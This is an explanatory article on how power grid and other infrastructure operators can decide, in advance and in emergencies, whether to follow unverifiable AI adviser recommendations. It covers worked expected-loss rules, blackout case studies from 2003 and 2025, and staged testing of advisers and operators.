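# How infrastructure operators can judge emergency advice from AI that they cannot check

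## What an AI adviser does in a control room, and why its advice can be impossible to check

Power grids, railways, air traffic and water supply are run from control rooms, where a few people on shift watch the system on screens and keep it within safe limits. Some of the companies that run these rooms now use, or are trying out, an AI *adviser*, which recommends actions but cannot carry them out. The *operator* is the person on shift with the authority to carry out an action or refuse it. On a quiet day, the operator can test a recommendation in a simulator, ask a colleague, or wait an hour to see what happens. In an emergency, all of these checks may be impossible, and the operator must then either follow advice that nobody has verified or reject advice that may well be right.

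### The control room and the N-1 rule

Much of the published work on advisers concerns the power grid. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the operator's job at RTE, which runs the French transmission grid. Operators steer power flows, fit planned outages into the day and, most importantly, prevent blackouts. They are engineers, and they spend more time studying problems than following rules. When a problem appears, they think of a fix, test it in a simulation tool and try another if it doesn't work. They have forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours, but they rely mostly on experience, which can take months to acquire when an operator moves to a different system. They see the grid only through a *state estimate*, a picture of its present condition that software computes from imperfect measurements.

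Their most common problem is congestion, when a line or transformer carries more power than is safe. Current heats a conductor and makes it expand, and past a certain point protection equipment disconnects the line. Heating takes time, so a line can carry somewhat more than its normal rating for some minutes.

A *contingency* is the loss of one or more components, such as a line or a generator. The *N-1 rule* requires that the system stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. For example, if two identical lines run side by side, each must be able to take over the other's load, so together they may carry only about half of their physical capacity. Koster (2025) observed operators at the Dutch transmission company TenneT and reports in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* that they sometimes let the load reach 100–120% of that limit, or 50–60% of physical capacity, knowing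 that the wrong failure during that period would cause an overload.

A *remedial action* is a step that brings the system back within its limits: switching lines, changing generation or cutting load. Switching costs little because it uses circuit breakers already in the substations, and Han, Xu and Hill (2026) note in *Power Grid Topology Control* that breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Changing generation costs money, since the grid company compensates the producers, and takes time, since somebody has to contact them. Cutting load leaves customers without power. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid company must take the effect of remedial actions into account when it analyses contingencies. A grid can therefore count as secure because of an action that nobody has taken yet and that has to work when it is needed.

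Rail dispatchers change the speed, path or platform of trains when a delay or defect disrupts the timetable. Air traffic supervisors split and merge sectors of airspace so that no controller has more aircraft than one person can handle. Water operators run pumps, valves and reservoirs to maintain pressure and quality. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues compared decisions in power, rail and air traffic and found them much alike, with tight deadlines, uncertain forecasts, conflicting goals and a very large number of possible actions.

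### Where advice stops and control begins

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people share with machines into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In a grid control room, sensors have long acquired the information, and software analyses much of it. An AI adviser also proposes an action, but the operator still carries it out.

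Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has moved one tool across that last boundary. The tool manages control energy, the reserve power that Swissgrid uses to hold the frequency at 50 hertz when generation and consumption don't match. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, it began as an adviser, and operators hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid even brought in interns at one stage to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned it into an autopilot. The software now works out how much control energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators monitor the overall situation and regularly check the results.

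Reviewing results afterwards, instead of approving each action beforehand, suits a decision that recurs all day, where a poor choice probably costs some money and the next one can correct it. It suits a rare emergency much less, since there may be no second attempt. With tools that only recommend actions, an operator must still approve them beforehand. In the demonstration that accompanies *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), software searches for switching actions once the grid leaves its safe state, runs a contingency analysis on the outcomes and presents a set of suggestions. The human operator makes the final decision. How much protection this gives depends on whether the operator can evaluate the suggestions.

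### Kinds of adviser, and how far each has come

Optimisers are the oldest kind. They take a mathematical model of the grid, an objective such as least cost or least overload, and a list of permitted actions, then search for the combination of actions that best meets the objective without breaking a limit. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by NESO, the body that runs Britain's electricity system, splits the problem into switches, which are either open or closed, and flows and voltages, which vary continuously. To calculate the flows, most tools use a simplified linear method called DC power flow, then check the best candidates with the full AC equations, which take about 18 times as long to solve on a network the size of Britain's. According to NESO, the simplified results are typically within 1–2% of the full ones, but errors can reach about 25%.

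Reinforcement-learning agents learn what to advise by practising repeatedly on a simulated grid. Every five minutes of simulated time, the agent can switch lines, change generation or use storage, and it receives a larger reward for keeping overloads smaller. After enough runs, it has learned which actions tend to bring high rewards and can propose one quickly. Much of this work goes back to RTE, which in 2020 outlined an assistant for its own operators that would filter information, recommend actions and learn from their feedback, with the human still in charge. RTE also built a simulator and initiated competitions on it. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, developed the approach that came first in 2022. On a simulated grid of 118 substations, it had a survival rate of 82%, against 75% for a method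 that could only change generation, and it cut the cost of changing generation by 60%. They expect smaller savings on a real grid.

Language models that call engineering software are the newest kind of AI adviser. The model reads the operator's question, chooses a program to run and explains the result in words, so the numbers come from the program. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, connect one to a *digital twin*, a simulation model of the real system that is updated with live data. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the company that manages 90% of the Texas load, lists recommending load cuts in an emergency as a potential use of language models. It also lists their weaknesses: they have little training data from power engineering and no safety guardrails, and their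 probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

At the end of 2026, only optimisers have a well-documented place in service, and most are used for planning rather than during emergencies. NESO counted 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly developed tools in operation. The companies mainly use them to plan within the day or a day ahead, and usually a support team runs the software and advises the operators. NESO found no tool that handled overload, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls TenneT's GridOptions the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. When *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* appeared in 2025, GridOptions covered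 eight substations and only day-ahead work. *Real-time calculation and visualization of corrective actions* describes an optimiser for the minutes after a contingency, but that tool comes from a Nordic research project.

Machine-learning systems are less advanced. NESO found a handful of companies in the early stages of implementing them. In 2023, however, Fuxjäger and colleagues saw "still a long way to a real control room", and *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) still uses a simulated benchmark. Language-model advisers are prototypes. Mylonas and colleagues offer theirs as a reference implementation for others to adapt. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to develop tools that tie generative AI to knowledge of grid physics,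 and to test them in the laboratory's own operations centre. PJM, a large American grid company, is also cautious in public. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), rules out talk of autonomous operation and names uses such as outage planning, forecasting and help with operator training.

### An overloaded line

In an invented example, two lines run in parallel and one of them trips. The other now carries 112% of its rating, a level the company permits for 15 minutes. The AI adviser proposes splitting a substation busbar and predicts that this will reduce the load on the remaining line to 94% of its rating. The operator could instead cut 150 MW of load. This is the *fallback action*, the known, dependable but disruptive step to take if the advice is not good enough to follow.

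A busbar is a heavy conductor inside a substation to which lines, generators and customers connect, a little like a power strip. Opening a switch in the middle splits it into two separate busbars. Everything can stay connected to one half or the other, but power that used to cross the substation has to take other routes, so some surrounding lines carry less power and others carry more.

If the prediction is right, the split costs almost nothing and no customer notices. But its effects are harder to foresee than those of the load cut. Han and colleagues point out that changing the network's layout can shift flows far away, while actions on load or generation have more local effects. The line would also be back at its full rating if the true flow were only about 6.4% above the prediction, and the simplified calculation can be off by more than that in bad cases. The 94% figure also doesn't show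 whether the rearranged grid would survive the loss of another line, as the N-1 rule requires.

### Why the operator may be unable to check

Three obstacles can keep the operator from checking the proposal. They often occur together, but it is useful to distinguish them because a solution to one may not help with the others.

One reason operators may be unable to check the advice is lack of time. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the load cut needs *m* minutes, the operator must order it by minute 15 − *m*. If the operator wants to try the split first and keep the load cut in reserve, and needs *s* minutes to carry out the split and see its effect, 15 − *s* − *m* minutes remain for checking. This assumes that a failed split does not push the flow above 112%, which could shorten the permitted time. The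 adviser's calculation also uses some of the available time, and NESO found that optimisers can need 2 to 15 minutes on very large networks with many constraints. Steiner writes that Swissgrid's operators had all the data they needed for their balancing decisions but often lacked the time to analyse them.

When data are missing or wrong, more time may not help. Suppose the state estimate shows a switch as closed when it is open. The adviser and the operator's simulator both use that estimate, so both compute 94%. Spending another hour on more careful simulator runs would only repeat the error.

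Bad inputs are common. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. It traced most of the pricing anomalies in its market to erroneous inputs, and some such problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Those are market data, not switch positions, but they show that errors can persist for months even in a well-staffed system. NESO found that many vendors build their own copy of the network model because connecting to the live control system is difficult, and these copies can differ. Some information never enters the model. Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, warn that tools for suggesting remedial actions may miss important constraints and operators' preferences.

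Fuxjäger and colleagues tested what happens when the forecast is wrong. They drew up switching plans for one forecast and then ran them on altered versions of it, with all wind power 10% higher or lower, or with wind 25% higher on one side of the grid and 25% lower on the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share did significantly worse than doing nothing and led to potentially disastrous overloads. They acknowledge that four altered forecasts make a crude test, and the agent could not adjust generation to help. Still, an operator given a single recommendation has no easy way to tell which group it belongs to.

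Finally, a plan may be too complex for a person to evaluate even with good data and plenty of time. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a "combinatorial explosion" in the number of possible switching actions. The 118-substation test grid has up to 2^532 configurations, a number with 161 digits, so nobody can confirm by inspection that the adviser has found the best one. The operator needs only a safe plan, not the best one, but checking safety also takes many calculations. The N-1 rule requires 248 for each configuration of the test grid, counting only its 186 lines and 62 generators. A plan with three switching steps passes through three new configurations and so needs 744 calculations, which software can do but a person working from a network diagram cannot.

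Current practice stays well short of this. NESO describes operators who carry out one switching action, or in rare cases two, from a set that engineers identified beforehand. Optimisers can propose larger packages, but the predicted benefit applies only if the operator carries out every action, so the operator cannot accept just the actions that make sense. Marot and colleagues object that current tools and workflows assess the grid at a single moment, which leaves the operator alone to work out what an action will mean some hours later. The software may also be opaque. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

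Splitting one busbar is relatively simple advice, so an operator who knows the substation could probably follow the reasoning behind it. The 15 minutes and the state estimate are bigger worries.

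## Deciding in advance which advice may be followed unchecked

Fifteen minutes is too short to work out how much risk is acceptable. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, report that grid operators usually judge risk without any tool for assessing it. During a disturbance they may have several tasks at once, each with its own time limit, while hundreds or thousands of alarms arrive. Some of the most serious tasks are so rare that an operator may go a whole career without performing one.

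A company can do most of this thinking beforehand. It can list the actions the adviser might recommend and decide, for each, whether the operator may follow the advice unchecked, must check it first, or should go straight to the fallback action. In an emergency, the operator then only has to recognise which case applies.

### Sorting the actions

The sorting depends on the time available, whether the operator can undo the action, the worst consequence, and the quality of the fallback action.

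Advice is useless when a problem is over in seconds, because nobody can read a recommendation and act on it in time. The company must then automate the response or run the grid with enough margin that it never needs one.

An action is reversible if the operator can undo it and still have time to do something else. Reclosing a busbar switch is quick, but it doesn't help much if the line is about to trip. An action that is reversible at minute 5 can therefore be irreversible by minute 12.

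The worst consequence depends as much on the state of the grid as on the action. If the grid has spare capacity, a bad switching action may overload only one line. On a stressed grid, it can start a cascade, in which each line that trips overloads the next. The cascading blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites cost estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone.

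A good fallback action is quick, dependable and suited to the problem. Cutting load relieves an overloaded line but doesn't fix every grid fault. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 even though their automatic load cuts worked as designed. Those defences mainly addressed a shortage of generation, but excessive voltage caused this blackout, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that companies should design the fallback in advance and not leave people to improvise it. For power grids, they suggest a range from cautious changes in generation to automatic protection and, as a last resort, controlled load cuts.

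### The time left for checking

The time budget is a subtraction:

time for checking = deadline − detection time − decision time − execution time

Detection time runs from the start of the problem until the operator knows about it. Decision time includes the adviser's calculation and the operator's reading and thinking. Execution time covers carrying out the action and seeing its effect, plus time for the fallback action if the operator wants to keep it in reserve.

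For the overloaded line, suppose that detection takes 1 minute, the decision 3, the busbar split 3 and the load cut 4. That leaves 15 − 1 − 3 − 7 = 4 minutes for checking, and the operator must start the split by minute 8. If detection takes 6 minutes instead, the result is −1, so even without any check the operator cannot try the split and still have time for the load cut. Late detection thus removes the time for checking and makes a mistake harder to repair.

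### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

In the 2003 blackout, most of the time available to act passed before operators detected the problem. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, failed shortly after 14:14. Its control system kept collecting valid measurements but no longer alerted operators to changes in them. Two servers then crashed. The computer staff restarted one at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms worked.

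Three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the system no longer met the N-1 rule after the loss at 15:05, and the operators needed to act but didn't know it. They first told the computer staff about the alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, puts the delay before they suspected the alarms had failed at more than 90 minutes. The cascade began at about 16:06. When the operators reported the alarm problem, 37 of the 61 minutes between the first line failure and the cascade had already passed.

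The regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to provide a second view, but its state estimator was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. The model was missing a line outage, so its results didn't match the measurements. An analyst corrected this but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on, then went to lunch. By the time somebody noticed, another line had tripped and the model was wrong again.

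FirstEnergy did receive correct information by telephone. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called about a line that had briefly tripped, but the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because it didn't match his own screens. He would probably have dismissed advice from an AI with better data for the same reason. The operators had some clues that their computers were faulty. At 14:25, for example, one of them discussed the failure of three remote consoles with a caller. But they went on trusting their screens and judging other information against them.

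The last phase of the Iberian blackout was far too fast for any of this. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the report of an inquiry by European grid companies and regulators, gives the timings. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation near Granada disconnected. Another 727 MW followed near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several provinces one second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first disconnection, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

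The generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. Many of them had been absorbing reactive power, and a surplus of reactive power raises the voltage, so each disconnection raised it further and set off the next. To counter this, Spain had shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators switched them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. Even with faster advice, a person would still have had to switch the reactors. The panel recommends controlling them automatically, which is the right category for an action that has to work within seconds.

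An adviser might have been more useful earlier. Between 12:03 and 12:22, operators dealt with two episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. They reduced exports and reconnected lines. The oscillations subsided, but these measures also raised the voltage. Operators then had about ten minutes in which they could have acted on a warning. An adviser might not have given one, because the voltage was still within its permitted range.

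Other emergencies fall between these two. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line and, a couple of minutes later, an unexpected loss of generation caused growing overloads. A couple of minutes may be enough to take an action the company has already approved, but hardly enough to study a new one.

### What to check

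"Checking the advice" can mean four different jobs, and they take very different amounts of work.

Checking whether the input data are right often takes a phone call rather than a computer. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, a MISO engineer suspected that a line had tripped, but the operator mistakenly told him it was in service. He spent about 20 minutes trying to make the state estimator work with the line in place. A call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, settled the question, and the contingency analysis ran successfully at 15:41. Sometimes operators lack the data to make a comparison. In Spain, they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied, according to pv magazine.

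The operator needs to know whether the grid will be within its limits after the action and still meet the N-1 rule. Normal flows before the action don't guarantee either. After FirstEnergy lost its first line in 2003, the loads on its key 345-kilovolt lines were still within their normal ratings, but investigators' simulations showed that one more loss could push lines above even their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy did not run that analysis at the time, and did not run it routinely.

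*What follows from the action?* A remedy for one problem can help cause another, as the response to the oscillations in Spain did. This check covers later steps, other kinds of trouble such as high voltage, and further losses. It could continue indefinitely, so the company has to decide beforehand how far to take it.

*Is there a better action?* The operator can usually skip this question in an emergency, because the advice only has to be better than the fallback action. The operator can look for the best plan once the line is back within its rating.

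The number of calculations grows quickly with the number of components lost at once. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses and 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). If one calculation takes a hundredth of a second, the single losses take 10 seconds and the pairs about 83 minutes. Three losses at once give about 166 million combinations, which would take 19 days. More processors help, and software can skip combinations that are plainly harmless, but somebody has to decide which combinations those are.

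The order in which components fail can matter too. Dai and colleagues describe the N-1-1 studies that grid planners use, in which one component fails, the operator takes corrective action, and then another fails. For a system of 1,000 components, counting each order separately gives 999,000 sequences, not including the different corrective actions the operator could take.

Such combinations do happen. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid, blamed the Iberian blackout on an accumulation of circumstances that went far beyond the N-1 rule. The company has an interest in that explanation, and the European panel also found faults in how Spain controlled its voltage. Still, both accounts describe several things going wrong together, which a check of single losses can miss.

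With four minutes available, the operator in the example should first confirm the switch positions and the line's measured load, since every other check relies on them, and then check single losses. The company can study pairs of losses ahead of time for the grid conditions it expects, and give the operator a list of the conditions under which the split is unsafe.

### When is unchecked advice worth following?

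Suppose that advice is either right or wrong, and that right advice costs nothing. Let *p* be the probability that it is right, *W* the loss from following wrong advice, and *D* the cost of the fallback action. Following the advice unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *W*. The fallback action costs *D* in every case. Unchecked advice is therefore the better choice only if

(1 − *p*) × *W* < *D*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *D*/*W*.

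The loss from cutting 150 MW of load is the unit here, so *D* = 1. If the loss from a wrong action is 200 times as large, *p* must exceed 1 − 1/200, or 99.5%. If it is only 20 times as large, *p* must exceed 95%.

Reversibility can account for nearly all of that difference. Suppose the operator can usually see that a split has failed and still cut load in time, but in one failure out of ten the line trips first. The average loss from wrong advice is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 200 = 20.9, compared with 200 if there were no time to cut load. Starting the split a few minutes earlier can thus lower the required *p* from 99.5% to about 95%, even if the adviser is no more accurate.

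A worse fallback also lowers the required *p*. If the load cut fails once in 200 attempts, again with a loss of 200, its expected loss rises from 1 to about 2 and the required *p* falls to 99%. If no fallback is left, *D* equals *W* and the required *p* is zero, so any advice with some chance of working is worth trying. A company whose rule permits almost any advice should improve its fallback.

A check gives the operator a third option. Suppose that it costs 0.1, catches 90% of wrong advice and mistakenly rejects 5% of right advice, and that the operator takes the fallback action after a rejection. With *p* = 98% and *W* = 200, following the advice unchecked has an expected loss of 0.02 × 200 = 4, and the fallback action costs 1. Checking first has four costs:

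- 0.1 for the check
- 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.049 for load cuts after the check rejects right advice
- 0.02 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.018 for load cuts after it catches wrong advice
- 0.02 × 0.10 × 200 = 0.4 for wrong advice that it misses

The total is about 0.57, so checking first is the best of the three. Advice that passes the check is right 99.8% of the time, which is above the 99.5% threshold. About 73% of the rejected advice would also have been right, but rejecting it still makes sense because an unnecessary load cut counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong split as a loss of 200.

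With these figures, checking first is best when *p* is between about 95.9% and 99.9%. Below that range the operator should cut load without checking, and above it the check costs more than it saves. If there is no time to check, the 99.5% threshold applies again, so at *p* = 98% the operator should cut load even though the adviser is almost certainly right.

### What the rule leaves out

A company can estimate *p* by testing the adviser, but the result is an average over the test cases, and a real emergency may not resemble them. Bad data can also make both the adviser and the check wrong. If half of all wrong advice comes from faulty data that the check also uses, the check catches 90% of the other half, or 45% of the total. The expected loss of checking first then rises from 0.57 to about 2.4, and the load cut becomes the better choice. The value of a check therefore depends heavily on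 whether it has its own source of information, as the phone call to PJM did.

Dai and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that expected performance is a weak guide when the stakes are high because rare conditions can account for most of the harm. They prefer to choose the action that does best in the worst of a range of plausible conditions. In the example, suppose the company knows only that *p* is between 97% and 99.9%. The worst expected loss is 6 for unchecked advice, 1 for the load cut and about 0.78 for checking first, so checking is still the best choice. But if *p* could be as low as 90%, the figure for checking rises to about 2.2 and the load cut becomes the best choice. Their approach avoids relying on a single value of *p*, but the company must still choose the range, and that choice can determine which action is best. Their paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't test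 the method in a control room.

The costs are also open to dispute. The customers who lose power in a load cut bear most of *D*, while a much larger group bears *W*, and the two groups may disagree about how *D* and *W* compare. Even after the event, the American cost estimates for 2003 differed by a factor of 2.5. If *W* could be anywhere from 80 to 200, the required *p* ranges from 98.75% to 99.5%. An adviser that is right 99% of the time would pass if *W* is 80 but fail if it is 200. The company should agree on the costs with its regulator beforehand, since an operator can't do so during a shift.

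Advice can also be partly right. The split might bring the line down to 102% of its rating instead of the predicted 94%, and a small extra load cut would then bring it within its rating. Suppose that 94% of recommendations work fully, 4% need an extra cut with a loss of 0.3, and 2% fail with a loss of 200. The expected loss is about 4. A company that counted every imperfect result as a failure would get 0.06 × 200 = 12, three times too much. It is better to list the possible outcomes, or at least the common ones, with a probability and a loss for each.

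### Rules for the overloaded line

The table applies the rule to five actions that the adviser might recommend for the overloaded line. The figures are invented. *p* is 98% for every action, though a real company would need a separate estimate for each kind of action. Times are in minutes from the start of the overload.

Changing generation costs money even when the advice is right. If that cost is *C*, the condition becomes *p* > (*W* − *D*)/(*W* − *C*), or *p* > 99.6% when *C* = 0.2. Reconnecting the tripped line could cause the largest loss, because the fault may still be there and people may be close to the wire.

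The operator also needs to decide when the permissions lapse. Dai and colleagues recommend choosing warning signals in advance and linking each to a response, such as a shorter list of permitted actions. Here, the operator may follow advice on switching or generation unchecked only while the state estimate agrees with the measurements. On the day of the 2003 blackout, MISO's software showed a large mismatch at about 12:15, almost four hours before the cascade. That mismatch would have been enough to suspend the permission under this rule.

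| Recommended action | Time it needs | Can the operator undo it? | Loss if wrong (*W*) | Fallback action | *p* must exceed | Rule set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 150 MW of load, from a list of approved customers | 4 minutes | Yes, by reconnecting them | 1 (an unnecessary cut) | This is the fallback | 0% | Follow unchecked; order it by minute 11 |
| Split the busbar, starting by minute 8 | 3 minutes | Yes, with time left to cut load | About 20 | Load cut | 95% | Check if the result will arrive by minute 8; otherwise follow unchecked |
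| Split the busbar, starting after minute 8 | 3 minutes | Not in time to cut load | 200 | Load cut, until minute 11 | 99.5% | Do not follow; cut load |
| Change generation | 10 minutes, with little effect before then | Not in time to cut load | 200 | Load cut | 99.6% | Follow only after a check that ends by minute 5; otherwise cut load |
| Reconnect the tripped line | 1 minute, plus time to confirm that the fault has gone | No, if the fault is still there | 1,000 | Load cut | 99.9% | Never follow unchecked; cut load unless a crew confirms in time that the line is safe |

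## Testing the adviser and its operators before relying on them

The rules for the overloaded line depend on *p*, the probability that the advice is right, and a company can only estimate *p* by testing the adviser. It also has to test its operators, because "check first" is a useful rule only if they notice wrong advice without rejecting too much right advice.

### Four stages of trials

It is sensible to start testing where mistakes do the least harm. The company first replays historical cases, then moves to a simulator, then runs the adviser in *shadow mode*, on live data but with its output hidden from the operators. It allows limited use on the real grid only after these tests.

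When engineers replay a past emergency to test the adviser, they should give it only what the control room had at the time, errors included. A replay of the 2003 blackout would use MISO's faulty model, not the accurate timeline investigators put together later. The records show only what followed from the operators' decisions, so if the adviser recommends something else, engineers have to simulate the outcome. They also need to leave out any case the developer used to train or tune the adviser.

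In a simulator, operators can use the adviser without risk in emergencies that have never occurred. They can also measure its speed there, but the company should apply its time limit to the slowest answer, not the average. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, but the slowest took 10.2 seconds.

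Shadow mode reveals faults in the connection between the adviser and the live system. The same controller had such a fault. In local tests, whenever the network's layout changed, its code recalculated how power would shift between lines. On the competition's platform, the code read the layout from an object that the platform never updated, so it kept using figures for the initial layout. Local testing could not have revealed this. But shadow mode can't show how operators respond to advice, and it mostly records quiet days.

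Limited use might mean a few reversible actions at a few substations, with engineers checking each prediction against the measured result. If the adviser predicts that a busbar split will bring a line to 94% of its rating and the line settles at 99%, nobody is harmed, but the same error could cause an overload on a day with less margin. A near miss like this should count as evidence against the adviser.

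| Stage | What to measure | What should stop the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cases | Share of right advice, including on days with bad data; comparison with the operators' own decisions | Advice that breaks a known limit, or that is worse overall than what the operators did |
| Simulator | Share of right advice for each kind of action; slowest answer; how often operators accept wrong advice and refuse right advice | More failures than the test plan allows; answers that use up the time for checking |
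| Shadow mode | Delays and missing data; disagreements with the operators, and who was right | An unexplained mismatch between the adviser's picture of the grid and the control room's |
| Limited use | Predicted and measured flows; how often operators skip the check | One harmful action; prediction errors beyond the agreed margin; operators who stop checking |

Stopping means going back at least one stage. The company should write these conditions down before the trials begin, because a team that has spent years on an adviser will probably find a reason to discount a particular failure.

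### How many cases are enough

Suppose that an adviser is right with probability *p* in each case, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is *p*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the adviser is better than some required value of *p*, the company needs enough cases that an adviser exactly at that value would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

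*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is the same as *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*.

The rules require *p* = 95% for an early busbar split, which takes 59 cases. A late split requires 99.5%, which takes 598, and reconnecting the tripped line requires 99.9%, which takes 2,995. The approximation 3/(1 − *p*) gives 60, 600 and 3,000.

A good adviser can easily fail such a test. One that is right 98% of the time exceeds the 95% requirement but has only about a 30% chance of giving 59 right answers in a row. A larger test that tolerates some failures is fairer. If the company uses 208 cases and allows up to five failures, it has the same 95% confidence, and the 98% adviser passes about 76% of the time.

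The company must choose the size of the test beforehand. A test of 598 cases is enough if the company allows no failures, and 947 cases are enough if it plans from the start to allow one. But a company that plans 598 cases and extends the test to 947 only after seeing one failure gives the adviser two chances to pass. An adviser that is right exactly 99.5% of the time would then pass with a probability of 7.6% instead of 5%.

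### Why real and simulated cases both fall short

Real emergencies are too rare to provide this many cases. A control room that had ten suitable overloads a year would need about six years to collect 59 cases and 60 years to collect 598. The grid, the staff and the adviser would all have changed long before then.

An adviser that makes a recommendation every five minutes in shadow mode will make 8,640 of them in 30 days. Most will be to do nothing, and consecutive recommendations concern nearly the same grid, so the test provides fewer than 8,640 independent cases.

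Simulated emergencies have a similar problem. Engineers may generate 600 cases by taking 30 basic situations and varying the load 20 times in each. If the adviser misunderstands one situation, it may fail in all 20 variants. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of a cluster and *r* is the correlation within it. With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.2, the 600 cases count as about 125 independent ones. A test without failures then supports a reliability of roughly 97.6%, rather than the 99.5% that 600 independent cases would support. The company also has to guess *r*, since a test without failures cannot show whether failures cluster.

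The simulator may also have an error that affects every case. An adviser that learned from that simulator will have the same error, so adding more simulated cases won't reveal it. Historical cases and limited use provide few tests, but they test the adviser against a real grid.

An update to the adviser reopens the question of whether to rely on it, because all the evidence concerns the old version. *A Rollout-Based Approach* shows how an improvement can cause new failures. Its controller completed 706 of 764 simulated weeks with a module for adjusting generation, and 682 without it. It completed 43 weeks only with the module and 19 only without it, so a company that added the module to a working adviser would have fewer failures overall but 19 new ones. The company should therefore rerun its saved cases on both versions and examine each case that only the old one got right.

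Small tests are a poor basis for accepting an update. During development, the same team compared two settings of its controller on 10 scenarios, and the new one scored 16.5 points higher. On 208 scenarios, it scored only 0.78 points higher, which was within the noise. In a later comparison on 10 scenarios, the new setting scored 4.2 points lower, and the team went back to the old one.

An adviser that keeps learning from operators' feedback, as RTE proposed in 2020, would keep changing after it was tested, so the results might no longer apply. One solution is to collect the feedback but apply it only in occasional updates, and test each update. A new line or substation could also invalidate the test results for an adviser trained on one grid layout, even if its software stayed the same. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson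 and colleagues, 2022) describes such an adviser, a neural network tested by researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and trained on a single grid model with a fixed layout.

### What the RTE competitions measured

The best-known public tests of grid-control software are RTE's "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions. Participants submit an agent that runs a simulated grid on its own, in five-minute steps, and the organisers score it on scenarios that the participants have not seen. The first edition used 10 of these scenarios and allowed only switching actions, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). Its grid was small, with 20 lines and 5 generators. By 2020 the grid had grown to 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

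*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a later 2020 competition that attracted more than 300 participants. Each agent had to get through 24 separate weeks without losing any load. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching the result of doing nothing scored 0, and completing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more points for reducing operating costs. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy differed from what the agents had seen in training.

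The winner averaged 59.26 in the first track and 51.06 in the second. Nine of the 24 weeks in the first track and seven in the second were not completed by any agent, and no agent earned any of the 20 points for lower costs. One agent had scored 58.21 in an earlier contest without an opponent. When the organisers ran it against the opponent on the same kind of grid, its score fell by two thirds, to 19.10, just from adding a kind of trouble that was missing from its training.

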